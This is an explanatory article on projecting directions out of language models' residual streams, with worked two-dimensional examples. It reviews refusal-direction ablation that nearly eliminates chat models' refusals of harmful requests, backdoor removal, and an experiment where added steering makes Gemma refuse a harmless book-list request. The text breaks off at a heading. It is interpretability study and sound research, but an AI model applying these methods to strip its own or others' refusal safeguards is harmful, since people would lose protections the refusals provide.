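# Why removing one direction from a language model can miss its target or remove other behaviours

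## What does it mean to project a direction out of a model?

Directional ablation, or projecting out a direction, is an edit to a neural network that deletes one component of the network's internal activity and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers apply it to large language models both to change what a model does and to find out how the model does it. If a model stops refusing harmful requests once a certain direction is removed, that direction evidently had something to do with refusing. It is harder to establish that the direction was the mechanism of refusal and of nothing else. Much of the difficulty is geometric and can be shown in two dimensions.

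### Directions in the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a vector, or list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, a fixed list that represents the token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it.

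Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from attention, which fetches information from other tokens, and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write the step roughly like this:

new stream = old stream + W_attn z_attn + W_mlp z_mlp

The z's are numbers the layer computes internally, and the two W's are matrices, or grids of learned weights, that convert those numbers into a form the stream can hold. The layer writes to the stream through these output matrices and reads from it through other matrices at the layer's entrance.

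Real streams are thousands of numbers wide. For illustration, take one that is two numbers wide. Suppose that on prompts the model refuses, the average activation (the value of the stream at some chosen layer and token) is (5, 5), and on prompts it answers, the average is (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference of means, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a vector of length 1:

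r = (0.6, 0.8)

This r is a behaviour direction, a unit vector in activation space whose presence is associated with a behaviour, in this case refusing. The inner product r·x measures how much of r an activation x contains. We calculate it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For the refused prompts, at (5, 5), it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. For the answered prompts, at (2, 1), it is 2, so the refused prompts are 5 units further along r.

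The inner product of two *unit* vectors is called their cosine similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The direction (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with r, while (0.8, −0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0. Two behaviour directions overlap when their cosine similarity is not zero. Cosine similarity can also help check whether a direction is a fluke of the prompts used to find it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions from 100 small samples, with 32 prompts on each side, to the direction from the full set, and finds a mean cosine similarity of 0.96. This suggests that the difference of means, though a crude estimate, varies little from sample to sample.

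The simplest way to use a direction is steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations. Adding −5r to (5, 5) gives (2, 1), which moves the average activation for refused prompts exactly onto the average for answered ones. But steering shifts every activation by the same amount. An activation that started at (2, 1) ends up at (−1, −3), where its component along r is −3, far below that of either original average.

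### Taking the component out

Projection adapts to the activation. It measures the component along r and subtracts precisely that much:

x' = x − r(r·x)

For x = (5, 5), the component along r is 7, so the edit subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6). The inner product of x' with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. For (2, 1), the component is 2, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and also leaves (0.8, −0.6). Before the edit, a later layer could distinguish the average refused prompt from the average answered prompt by their components along r. The edit moves both averages to the same point, so no measurement can distinguish them, though individual prompts will still scatter around that point.

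Applying the projection a second time changes nothing, because there is no component left to subtract. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, applies the same operation to a stream of 5,120 dimensions. In a suitably rotated coordinate system, projecting out k mutually perpendicular directions sets k coordinates to zero and leaves the other 5,120 − k unchanged, so removing one direction leaves 5,119 unchanged. Changing only one coordinate doesn't guarantee an equally narrow effect on behaviour, because the effect depends on what the model uses that coordinate for.

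There is a second trap, in the number zero. Projection sets the component along r to 0, but in the example the usual level on answered prompts was 2. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that earlier methods took the zero point for a natural "absent" setting without justification, when typical activations lie far from it. Their remedy is to put the ordinary level back after the subtraction:

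x'' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m), where m is the average without the behaviour

In the example with m = (2, 1), the added term is 2r = (1.2, 1.6), and (5, 5) goes to (2, 1) instead of (0.8, −0.6). Adding a further multiple of the difference of means extends the same formula to steering, and the size of that multiple sets how strongly the behaviour shows. The correction made a large difference on one of the ten models tested, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The model produced strings of digits and word fragments after plain projection and coherent text after the corrected version.

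If removing a direction damages a model so badly that it outputs only gibberish, the model will also stop refusing requests. The loss of a behaviour is therefore evidence about the direction only if the model otherwise still works.

### Editing the weights instead

So far the edit happens while the model runs: something intercepts the stream and subtracts. The alternative is to change the weights once, so that the component never appears. For an output matrix W, weight orthogonalisation replaces it with

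W' = W − r(rᵀW)

Here rᵀW is the row of inner products of r with each column of W. Each column is one pattern that the layer can write to the stream, and the formula applies the projection from the last section to every column. Suppose W has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and the layer's internal numbers are z = (1, 1). The layer writes Wz = (4, 2), whose component along r is 4. The edited matrix has the rows (1.92, −0.32) and (−1.44, 0.24), and it writes (1.6, −1.2), whose component along r is 0. With different internal numbers, the edited matrix would write a different vector, but its component along r would still be 0.

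Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proved in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this edit has exactly the same effect as projecting the direction out of the activations, if it is applied to everything that writes to the stream. That means the embedding matrix, the positional embedding if the model has one, every attention and MLP output matrix, and the output biases (constants that a layer adds whatever its input).

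The projection P maps x to Px = x − r(r·x), and projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting the parts and then adding them. The proof compares two copies of a model. In copy A, we keep the original weights and apply P to the stream after every addition. In copy B, we apply P beforehand to every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, and don't project the stream itself.

For each incoming token, copy A looks up the embedding e and projects it to Pe, while copy B already has Pe stored in its embedding matrix. Both streams therefore contain Pe, which has no component along r.

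Suppose they still agree just before some later layer, and call the shared value h. Both copies read the same h with the same reading weights, so both arrive at the same internal numbers z. This holds for attention too, because the streams agree at every token. Copy A then adds Wz and the bias b and projects the total:

P(h + Wz + b) = Ph + PWz + Pb = h + (PW)z + Pb

The last step holds because h has no component along r, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Copy B adds (PW)z + Pb to h, which gives the same vector. The two streams are therefore equal after this layer and every later one, up to the output.

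In the running example, suppose the activation (5, 5) is the sum of an embedding (1, 3) and the layer's contribution (4, 2). Projecting the direction out of each part gives (−0.8, 0.6) and (1.6, −1.2), which add up to (0.8, −0.6), the same x' as before.

The proof fails if only the layer's output matrix is edited. The stream then becomes (1, 3) + (1.6, −1.2) = (2.6, 1.8), which has a component along r of 3. That component came from the embedding, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, what one layer has written persists unless another layer actively deletes it. Later layers can also write new material along r, so editing a single matrix removes one contribution but leaves the direction in use. Partial edits are common in practice. Kim and colleagues use weight orthogonalisation to remove a backdoor (a hidden trigger, planted in training, that switches on unwanted behaviour), but they edit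 only layers 12 to 34, so whatever the earlier layers wrote along the direction stays in the stream.

The activation edit and the weight edit have the same effect when the output matrix writes straight into the stream, as it does in many models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats the two as interchangeable because they are mathematically identical in effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes an exception in Google's Gemma-2 models, where a normalisation step after the MLP rescales the output and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, the gain. Stretching coordinates by different amounts can change a vector's direction. For example, (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to r = (0.6, 0.8), but doubling its second coordinate gives (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r. The textbook weight edit can therefore let some of the direction back in,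 so a researcher has to check before reporting it as equivalent to projection on such a model.

The formula W − r(rᵀW) has a near twin, which looks almost the same on the page and does something else:

W'' = W − (Wr)rᵀ

In the first version, r multiplies the matrix from the left, on the output side, while in the second it multiplies from the right, on the input side. The second version therefore suits a matrix that reads from the residual stream. Applied to an activation x, the edited matrix gives Wx − Wr(r·x), which equals W(x − r(r·x)). This is what the layer would have computed from the projected activation, but the component along r stays in the stream, where other layers can still read it.

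Suppose the reading matrix is the single row (2, 1), which computes twice the first coordinate plus the second. On the activation (5, 5) it gives 15. A quantity like this, which later layers compute from an activation and act on, is called a read-out. Removing r = (0.6, 0.8) from the row leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which gives 1 on the unedited activation (5, 5). The original row also gives 1 on the projected activation (0.8, −0.6), so editing the row and projecting the activation have the same effect on this read-out. The two edits differ for every other matrix that reads from the stream, because editing the row leaves 7 units of r in the stream.

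Elhage and colleagues multiply the reading matrix of a late layer by the writing matrix of an early one to get what they call virtual weights, which describe how strongly the late layer picks up what the early one wrote. Both edits remove the part of such a link that runs through r. Editing one writer does this for the links between that writer and all its readers, while editing one reader does it for the links between that reader and everything upstream. Only editing all writers or all readers removes r from every link. Even after all readers are edited, the component along r can still affect what they read, because most models rescale the stream before a layer reads it, and the scale depends on the length of the whole vector, including that component.

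### Refusal in thirteen chat models

The work that made this edit popular began as a search for the refusal circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads that produce refusal. Arditi's team described that search in April 2024, in a preview of their paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They found rough outlines of the circuit but gained little insight, so they moved to a higher level and asked whether many different harmful requests produce one common feature in the residual stream, which then triggers refusal. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal where there was none.

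Arditi and colleagues took 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and computed the difference between each model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then projected one direction per model out of the residual stream at every layer and token. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the refusal score, which is the share of answers to harmful instructions that contain a stock refusal phrase, fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Phrase-matching cannot distinguish a helpful answer from a garbled one, so the team also used a separate classifier to judge whether the answers contained harmful content.

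The reverse experiment added the direction on harmless instructions, at a single layer and at about the strength it has on harmful ones, and the models began to refuse. When asked for five books on machine learning, Google's Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that the information could be unethical and potentially harmful. The paper presents this result as less surprising than the first, because other groups had already induced refusals by adding a direction. The new result was blocking refusal in open-ended answers across this many models.

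Two details of the set-up limit what the result shows. First, the two averages come from harmful and harmless prompts, and they differ in refusal only because the model refuses the harmful ones. The difference of means therefore mixes harmfulness with refusal, and the researchers say openly that they use the name "refusal direction" for convenience. The direction might represent harm, danger or something with no human description. Second, each layer supplies a candidate direction, and the researchers had to pick one. For the preview they looked only at how well removing a candidate suppressed refusal. For the paper they also required that adding it should induce refusal and that removing it should barely alter the model's output on harmless prompts. A direction that met these requirements was bound to do well on similar prompts afterwards, so the discovery is that all 13 models had one.

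### What "isolating a mechanism" can mean

Saying that Arditi and colleagues isolated the mechanism of refusal can mean three different things.

One claim is that the direction is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour does not occur without it. The erasing experiment tests this directly and provides strong evidence for the models and prompts studied. It does not show that this is the only necessary direction, just as a car needs a fuel pump as well as a battery to run. Later studies found several directions involved in refusal.

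Another claim is that the direction is *sufficient*, meaning that adding it produces the behaviour even when nothing else would prompt it. The refused request for a book list supports this claim, which applies to the model from that layer onwards, with all its other machinery in place. Adding the direction sets off the refusal, but this doesn't show how earlier layers compute the direction from a request or how later layers turn it into words.

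The remaining claim is that the direction is *exclusive*, meaning that it serves refusal and no other behaviour. An edit is selective if it changes its target and nothing else, which is possible only if the direction it removes is more or less exclusive. Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as necessary and sufficient, but they do not claim that it is exclusive. Their two main experiments could not have established exclusivity, because they measure only refusal and the harmfulness of answers. A direction that carried refusal and several other behaviours would get the same scores.

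Besides applying the filter on harmless prompts, they checked for side effects with standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics. Most of the edited models scored about as well as before, although scores for truthfulness fell. These results rule out general damage, which was a reasonable worry given the recurrent network's nonsense output. They are much less informative about the behaviours most likely to share a direction with refusal. For example, a model could stop warning people about drug interactions and still answer every algebra question correctly.

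Kim and colleagues saw this happen when they projected a backdoor direction out of a model without special precautions. The backdoor weakened, but the model also became more willing to give harmful answers, even though they had not targeted refusal. A similar side effect can occur in the two-number stream. Removing r reduced the row (2, 1)'s read-out from 15 to 1, yet nothing in how r was computed, from the averages of refused and answered prompts, ties that read-out to refusal.

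## What happens to a second direction when the first is projected out?

Suppose the two-number stream also carries a second behaviour, such as adding a warning to an answer, along the direction (1, 0). This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out r subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) from it and leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is shorter and points in a different direction. So an edit meant to remove refusal also changes the direction for warnings.

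### The loss grows with the square of the overlap

Let v be the unit vector that the edit removes, u the unit vector for the other behaviour, and ρ their cosine similarity, u·v. The component of u along v is ρ, so the projection turns u into u − ρv. The squared length of a vector is its inner product with itself:

(u − ρv)·(u − ρv) = u·u − 2ρ(u·v) + ρ²(v·v) = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

With ρ = 0.6 this gives 0.64, and (0.64, −0.48) does have a squared length of 0.4096 + 0.2304 = 0.64.

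| Cosine ρ | Squared length lost | Squared length left | Length left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.91 | 0.954 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.436 |

Projecting out one direction removes a fraction of the second direction's squared length equal to the square of the cosine between them. The loss is therefore small when the directions overlap only slightly, rising from 9% at a cosine of 0.3 to 81% at 0.9. The sign makes no difference, so if the cosine is −0.6, projecting out either direction removes 36% of the other's squared length. It matters whether a researcher reports length or squared length, since a direction that loses 36% of its squared length loses only 20% of its length.

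When two directions have a cosine of −1, projecting out one removes the other entirely. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built this case in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions. Projecting out B's direction raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Always reporting A as absent would have produced an error of about 0.041, based on how often and how strongly A occurred, so the edited network was useless for A. When the researchers instead left the four numbers alone and divided B's output by 17, the error on A stayed at 0.020, but B was as easy to detect as before. They also derive the 1 − ρ² formula, but warn that it describes the length of a direction inside the network and doesn't predict the error at the output.

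Subtracting only a fraction f of the component along v removes less of u, but it is no more selective than full removal unless the two behaviours respond differently to a loss of the same size. A lemma in *Centered Ablation* (2026) gives the squared length of u after such an edit as 1 − f(2 − f)ρ². At f = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.73, compared with 0.64 after full removal, but the target also keeps half of its component. The component of v along itself falls by f and the component of u along itself falls by fρ², so the ratio of u's loss to v's is ρ² for any f.

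Rescaling the stream before a layer reads it, as most models do, doesn't help much either. If κ is the cosine between the whole activation and v, rescaling to the old length multiplies what remains by 1/√(1 − κ²). For an activation consisting only of u, this would bring the length back from 0.8 to 1. A real activation has many other components, so κ is often modest. At κ = 0.2 the factor is about 1.02, which restores almost none of the loss along u.

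### Two reasons why a reading falls

So far u has been the whole activation. Now let the activation contain an amount a of u and an amount b of v, so that x = au + bv. A later layer that measures the component along u gets

u·x = a + ρb

The reading already includes some of v, because v has a component along u. The component along v is v·x = b + ρa, and projecting it out gives

x' = au + bv − (b + ρa)v = a(u − ρv)

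The reading along u is now a(1 − ρ²), which is ρb + ρ²a lower than before. The ρb term was v's contribution to the reading. The ρ²a term was lost from u's own contribution because u lies partly along v.

In the two-number stream, the average activation on refused prompts was (5, 5). This equals 1.25 × (1, 0) + 6.25 × (0.6, 0.8), so a = 1.25 and b = 6.25. The edit reduces the reading along the warning direction (1, 0) from 5 to 0.8, a fall of 4.2. Of this, 0.6 × 6.25 = 3.75 comes from removing the refusal component, and 0.36 × 1.25 = 0.45 comes from damage to the warning component.

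About nine tenths of the fall from 5 to 0.8 came from removing refusal's contribution to the warning reading, and only the rest from losing part of the warning component itself. An experimenter who sees only the total may wrongly conclude that the edit nearly destroyed the representation of warnings. The model's behaviour may change in either case. If a later layer adds a warning whenever the reading exceeds 3, the warning disappears whichever cause lowered the reading. Comparing prompts where b is close to 0 with the rest helps to separate the two causes, because on those prompts the ρ²a term accounts for nearly all of the fall.

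The edit can also raise the reading. With a = 1 and b = −1, the reading rises from 0.4 to 0.64 because the edit removes a negative component along v that had been lowering it.

In this two-direction example, the edit doesn't destroy any information about a as long as u and v are not parallel, because dividing the new reading by 1 − ρ² recovers a exactly. But the later layers of a trained model don't make that correction, since they apply the same weights as before to the changed activation. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), projecting out directions that distinguish languages badly disrupted a classifier trained on the original activations, yet a linear classifier could still identify the language from the edited ones.

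### A shared part and a specific part

With more than two directions, the cosines alone leave open *why* the directions overlap. A simple model assumes that they have one ingredient in common. Take several classes of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech and refusals to help with fraud, and write the class-specific direction of class i as

d_i = √c s + √(1 − c) t_i

Let the direction for class i be d_i = √c s + √(1 − c) t_i, where s is a direction that all the classes share and t_i belongs to class i only. The vectors s and all the t_i are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The squared length of d_i is therefore c + (1 − c) = 1, and two different class directions have an inner product of √c × √c = c. So c is both the shared fraction of the squared length and the cosine between any two class directions.

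Take c = 0.6. Then d_1 is 0.775 s + 0.632 t_1, and d_2 is 0.775 s + 0.632 t_2. Projecting out d_1 turns d_2 into

d_2 − 0.6 d_1 = 0.310 s − 0.379 t_1 + 0.632 t_2

The squared length is now 0.096 + 0.144 + 0.400 = 0.64, so the edit removes 36% of the original, which matches the formula. The loss is uneven. The shared part shrinks by 60%, the part specific to class 2 is unchanged, and the direction gains a negative t_1 component that it didn't have before.

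Directions measured in real models can look broadly like this. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies language models' errors on medical questions, 88% of the vector for each type of error lay along a shared direction that separated wrong answers from right ones. The part specific to each type averaged 0.119, compared with 0.370 when the error-type labels were shuffled. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found one direction that accounted for 61–64% of the total squared length of four emotion directions in a speech model. At one layer, three of the emotions had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared direction, but sadness had an absolute cosine of only 0.245, so using a single c for every pair is a simplification.

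### The damage depends on what later layers read

A later layer responds to some read-out of d_2 rather than to its length, and different read-outs of the same edited direction give very different values. The last row below shows a read-out that compares class 2 with class 1, scaled to length 1.

| Read-out along | On d_2 before | On d_2 after removing d_1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.775 | 0.310 | −60% |
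| d_2 | 1.000 | 0.640 | −36% |
| t_2 | 0.632 | 0.632 | none |
| (t_2 − t_1)/√2 | 0.447 | 0.716 | +60% |

The cosine between d_1 and d_2 is 0.6 in every row. Removing the hate speech direction will considerably weaken refusals of fraud if refusal depends on the shared part, but will not affect them if they depend on t_2.

For any read-out w and any activation x, the projection changes the reading as follows:

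w·x' = w·x − (w·v)(v·x)

The change is the product of v·x, the amount of v in the activation, and w·v, the extent to which the later layer reads v. Overlap between behaviour directions affects v·x, but the cosine between two behaviour directions contains no information about w·v. Even a large overlap does no harm if w·v is zero.

The formula also allows the effects to be asymmetric. If behaviour 1 depends on a read-out along s and behaviour 2 on a read-out along t_2, removing d_1 leaves behaviour 2's read-out of d_2 unchanged, but removing d_2 cuts behaviour 1's read-out of d_1 by 60%. Cosine similarity can't reflect this difference because it is the same whichever direction is removed.

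Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* by steering three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and having another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering adds a multiple of v instead of projecting v out, but it also changes a read-out in proportion to w·v. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions of the cosine explained 23%. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

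The shared-plus-specific model can easily produce effects of opposite sign. If behaviour 1 depends on s and behaviour 2 on t_2 − t_1, adding d_1 lowers the read-out for behaviour 2, while adding d_2 raises the read-out for behaviour 1, even though the two directions have a cosine of +0.6. This is only one possible explanation, because real layers are not linear and the scores come from whole answers.

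The cosine was somewhat more useful in a smaller study, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which steered seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The geometry of the directions predicted effects on other behaviours significantly but only modestly. Overlap therefore seems useful as a warning sign but a poor substitute for testing the other behaviour.

In the speech model, steering depended heavily on the shared part. After the researchers removed it from the steering vector for anger, the score for angry speech fell to 0.016, lower than with no steering. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Its steering vectors came from finished answers, and they worked much less reliably without the component they shared with the model's state just before answering.

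*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives contrary evidence. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For nine models, the study split the contributions of important SAE features into a part along the dominant direction of the activations and a part at right angles to it, then measured how much removing each part worsened the model's text prediction. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, removing the whole contributions worsened prediction by 0.825 on the study's scale, compared with 0.138 for the dominant part and 0.589 for the part at right angles. Across the nine models, removing only the part at right angles produced between 71% and 107% of the full effect. Because the prediction loss is non-linear, the effects of removing the two parts need not add up to the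 full effect, but the results show that a direction can dominate the geometry of the activations and still contribute little to the output.

Researchers can also start from the output and look for the directions it is sensitive to. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions. It split each steering vector into two parts, one inside and one outside a two-dimensional subspace that strongly influences which answer label the model picks. The part inside had an effect of 0.157 on the measure used, compared with 0.043 for the part outside. To predict the side effects of a projection, researchers would want this kind of information for every behaviour at risk, which is much harder to obtain than a table of cosines.

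### The remaining directions still overlap

Suppose a researcher projects out d_1 and then compares the directions for classes 2 and 3. They have become d_2 − c d_1 and d_3 − c d_1, with an inner product of

c − c² − c² + c² = c(1 − c)

Each has a squared length of 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c). Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives their cosine:

c(1 − c) / ((1 − c)(1 + c)) = c/(1 + c)

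For c = 0.6 this is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The edit reduces the overlap between the remaining classes but leaves much of it, because d_1 is a mixture of s and t_1 rather than s alone. Projecting out d_1 leaves 40% of the reading along s in every other class.

The remaining directions still have equal cosines with one another, so the same calculation applies to the next removal, with c/(1 + c) in place of c. Each removal adds 1 to the reciprocal of the cosine, since (1 + c)/c = 1/c + 1. After m removals, the cosine is therefore 1/(1/c + m) = c/(1 + mc).

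| Classes removed | Cosine between remaining classes | Reading along s left | Squared length left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 40% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 18% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 6% | 0.44 |

The first removal takes out most of the shared part, and each later one takes out less. In this model, a cosine of 0.375 between two classes after the first edit comes from what is left of the shared part, not from a second common mechanism. The squared length of each untouched class's direction approaches 0.4 but never falls below it, because removing other classes' directions doesn't change its specific part.

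Projecting out the shared direction s would bring all the remaining cosines to 0 in one step. In practice s is unknown, and projecting out the obvious estimate, an average of the class directions, makes the cosines negative. The average of three class directions is s plus a third of each t. When we project it out of all three, the remainders add up to zero, and any two of them have a cosine of −0.5. This probably explains much of why removing the estimated shared direction from the speech model moved the cosine between anger and happiness from +0.69 to −0.56. Three of the four emotions lay close to the shared direction, so we would expect a value near −0.5 even if the model doesn't represent anger and happiness as opposites.

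### Removing two directions one after the other

The last table applies only if the second step removes what is left of d_2 after d_1 is projected out. If the researcher projects out the original d_2 instead, some of d_1 returns.

Two directions are enough to see this. Let ρ = 0.6, and take an activation with u·x = 1 and v·x = 0. Projecting out v therefore does nothing. Projecting out u then gives x − u, and the component along v becomes

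v·(x − u) = 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

Removing v and then u can give an activation a component along v that it didn't have at the start. In the two-number stream, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation starts at (1, −0.75). Removing v leaves it unchanged, and removing u then moves it to (0, −0.75), which has a component of −0.6 along v. In the opposite order, the activation moves to (0, −0.75) and then to (0.36, −0.27), which has no component along v but 0.36 along u. In both cases, the final activation has a component along the direction removed first. Removing both directions completely would leave (0, 0), because together they span the plane.

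Repeating the pair of removals shrinks the leftover further. In this plane, each extra projection multiplies its length by the cosine, 0.6, so ten more would reduce it to 0.6% of its current length. With a cosine of 0.9, ten more would still leave 35%.

Removing directions one after another also breaks the equivalence between editing activations and editing weights. The proof for a single direction relied on a second projection changing nothing. But applying the pair "remove v, then u" a second time does change the result: the first pass takes (1, −0.75) to (0, −0.75), and the second takes that to (0, −0.27). Editing the activations at every layer therefore keeps shrinking the leftover component along v, whereas editing the weights applies the pair only once to everything written to the stream, so the leftover remains.

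How much the order matters in practice depends on how the researcher chooses the later directions. In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) used a series of projections to remove bias from text representations in several languages. Removing what the languages had in common before the directions specific to each one performed similarly to the reverse order. They attribute this to the stability of the main bias directions. Their method also estimates each new direction from data that has already been through the earlier projections, so the new direction is at right angles to those already removed, and a later step can't bring back what an earlier one took out.

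Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, found a much larger effect in a different setting. The method merged eight image classifiers into one by removing from each classifier's weight changes whatever overlapped with the others' changes. Removing only the overlap with classifiers earlier in the list gave an average accuracy 18.4 points lower than removing the overlap with all the others at once. Part of that drop may come from classifiers later in the list losing more of their changes, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the leftover alone.

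### Removing both at once

The remedy is to remove the *span* of the two directions, which is everything one can build by adding multiples of them. For that we need an orthonormal basis of the span. Keep v as the first basis vector. Take the part of u at right angles to v, which is u − ρv, and divide it by its length:

e_1 = v and e_2 = (u − ρv)/√(1 − ρ²)

Then subtract both components:

x' = x − e_1(e_1·x) − e_2(e_2·x)

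In the example, e_1·x = 0 and e_2·x = 1/0.8 = 1.25. The component of e_2 along u is 0.8, so the reading along u falls from 1 to 1 − 1.25 × 0.8 = 0. The reading along v stays at 0 because e_2 is at right angles to v. The order no longer matters, because starting with u would give a different basis for the same span, and therefore the same x'.

Measuring the components along the original u and v and subtracting both at once counts their overlap twice. If u and v are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6, an activation with a component of 1 along each ends up with −0.6 along each.

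This method of building the basis one vector at a time is called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, and it works for any number of directions. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses it to remove the span of several SAE features from a sentence's representation. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) instead obtains an orthonormal basis by projecting out one direction and then estimating the next from the projected data.

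The amount to subtract can also be computed from the original directions. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, stack the directions as the rows of a matrix V and subtract Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺Vx from the activation. The matrix VVᵀ contains the inner products between the directions, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works when some directions are redundant. In the example, the formula converts the readings (1, 0) into the coefficients 1.5625 and −0.9375, and subtracts 1.5625u − 0.9375v. This equals 1.25e_2, so the result is the same as before. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2022), a mathematical reference text, recommends building the orthonormal basis first for large problems because doing so takes far less computation.

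Joint removal guarantees that neither direction is left in the stream, but it removes more. A third direction loses a fraction of its squared length equal to the sum of its squared cosines with the orthonormal basis vectors of the removed subspace. In the shared-plus-specific model with c = 0.6, an untargeted class direction loses 36% of its squared length when one other class direction is removed, and 45% when two are. Wang and colleagues removed subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from two chat models to suppress refusals of harmful requests. Removing one dimension was enough, and in the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, removing three or five began to make the answers incoherent.

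## Why do directions learned for different behaviours overlap?

Directions for two behaviours can overlap even if the behaviours share no mechanism. For example, a cosine of 0.6 between the directions for refusing hate speech and refusing fraud may arise because both directions contain the same benign average, because the model stores more features than it has dimensions, or because the cosine depends mostly on a few dimensions that matter little to either behaviour. The two refusals may also have a component in common. Projecting out one direction does the same damage to the other whatever caused the overlap.

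### The same benign prompts in every direction

A common way to compute class-specific directions is to subtract the same benign average from the average for each class. This alone can make the directions overlap. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, and the average is (1, 0, 0) for hate speech, (0, 1, 0) for fraud and (0, 0, 1) for benign prompts. The two refusal directions, before scaling, are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their inner product is 1 and each has a squared length of 2, so their cosine is 0.5, even though the hate speech and fraud averages are at right angles.

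The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Let all the averages lie at distance R from a common centre g, so that μ_i = g + Rq_i for class i and μ_0 = g + Rq_0 for the benign prompts, where the q's are orthonormal. The centre cancels when we subtract, which leaves μ_i − μ_0 = R(q_i − q_0). For two classes, the inner product is

R²(q_1·q_2 − q_1·q_0 − q_0·q_2 + q_0·q_0) = R²(0 − 0 − 0 + 1) = R²

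The dot product of the directions for any two different classes reduces to q_0·q_0 = R², which comes entirely from the benign average. Each direction has a squared length of 2R², so the cosine between any two is R²/(2R²) = 0.5.

The cosine is 0.5 only when the classes and the benign average are equally far from the centre. If the classes lie at distance a from the centre and the benign average at distance b, the cosine is b²/(a² + b²). It is 0 when the benign average is at the centre and 0.8 when the benign average is twice as far from the centre as the classes are.

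This arrangement is a case of the shared-plus-specific model, with c = 0.5 and s = −q_0. A good fit to that model therefore doesn't show that refusals have something in common, since s may be whatever sets the benign prompts apart, such as their topics or length. The language model could still use s, for instance by refusing anything that lacks the usual marks of a harmless request, but the cosine isn't evidence that it does.

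One check is to compare two classes directly. The difference μ_1 − μ_2 = R(q_1 − q_2) does not include the benign average, and its length is √2R, the same as the distance from either class to the benign average. A cosine of 0.5 between directions of equal length means that the three averages form an equilateral triangle, so the two kinds of refused prompt are as far from each other as from harmless ones. At a cosine of 0.9, the distance between the classes would be only 0.45 times their distance to the benign average.

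With four classes, a researcher can also compare μ_1 − μ_2 with μ_3 − μ_4. These differences have no average in common, so their cosine is 0 in the arrangement above. If the two differences do overlap, the benign prompts can't be the reason.

Comparing the two classes directly also cancels anything they share, so it can show that they differ but can't detect a common component. To look for one, we need a separate set of benign prompts for each class, matched to it in topic and wording. Splitting one benign set at random doesn't help, because both halves have nearly the same average.

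### More features than dimensions

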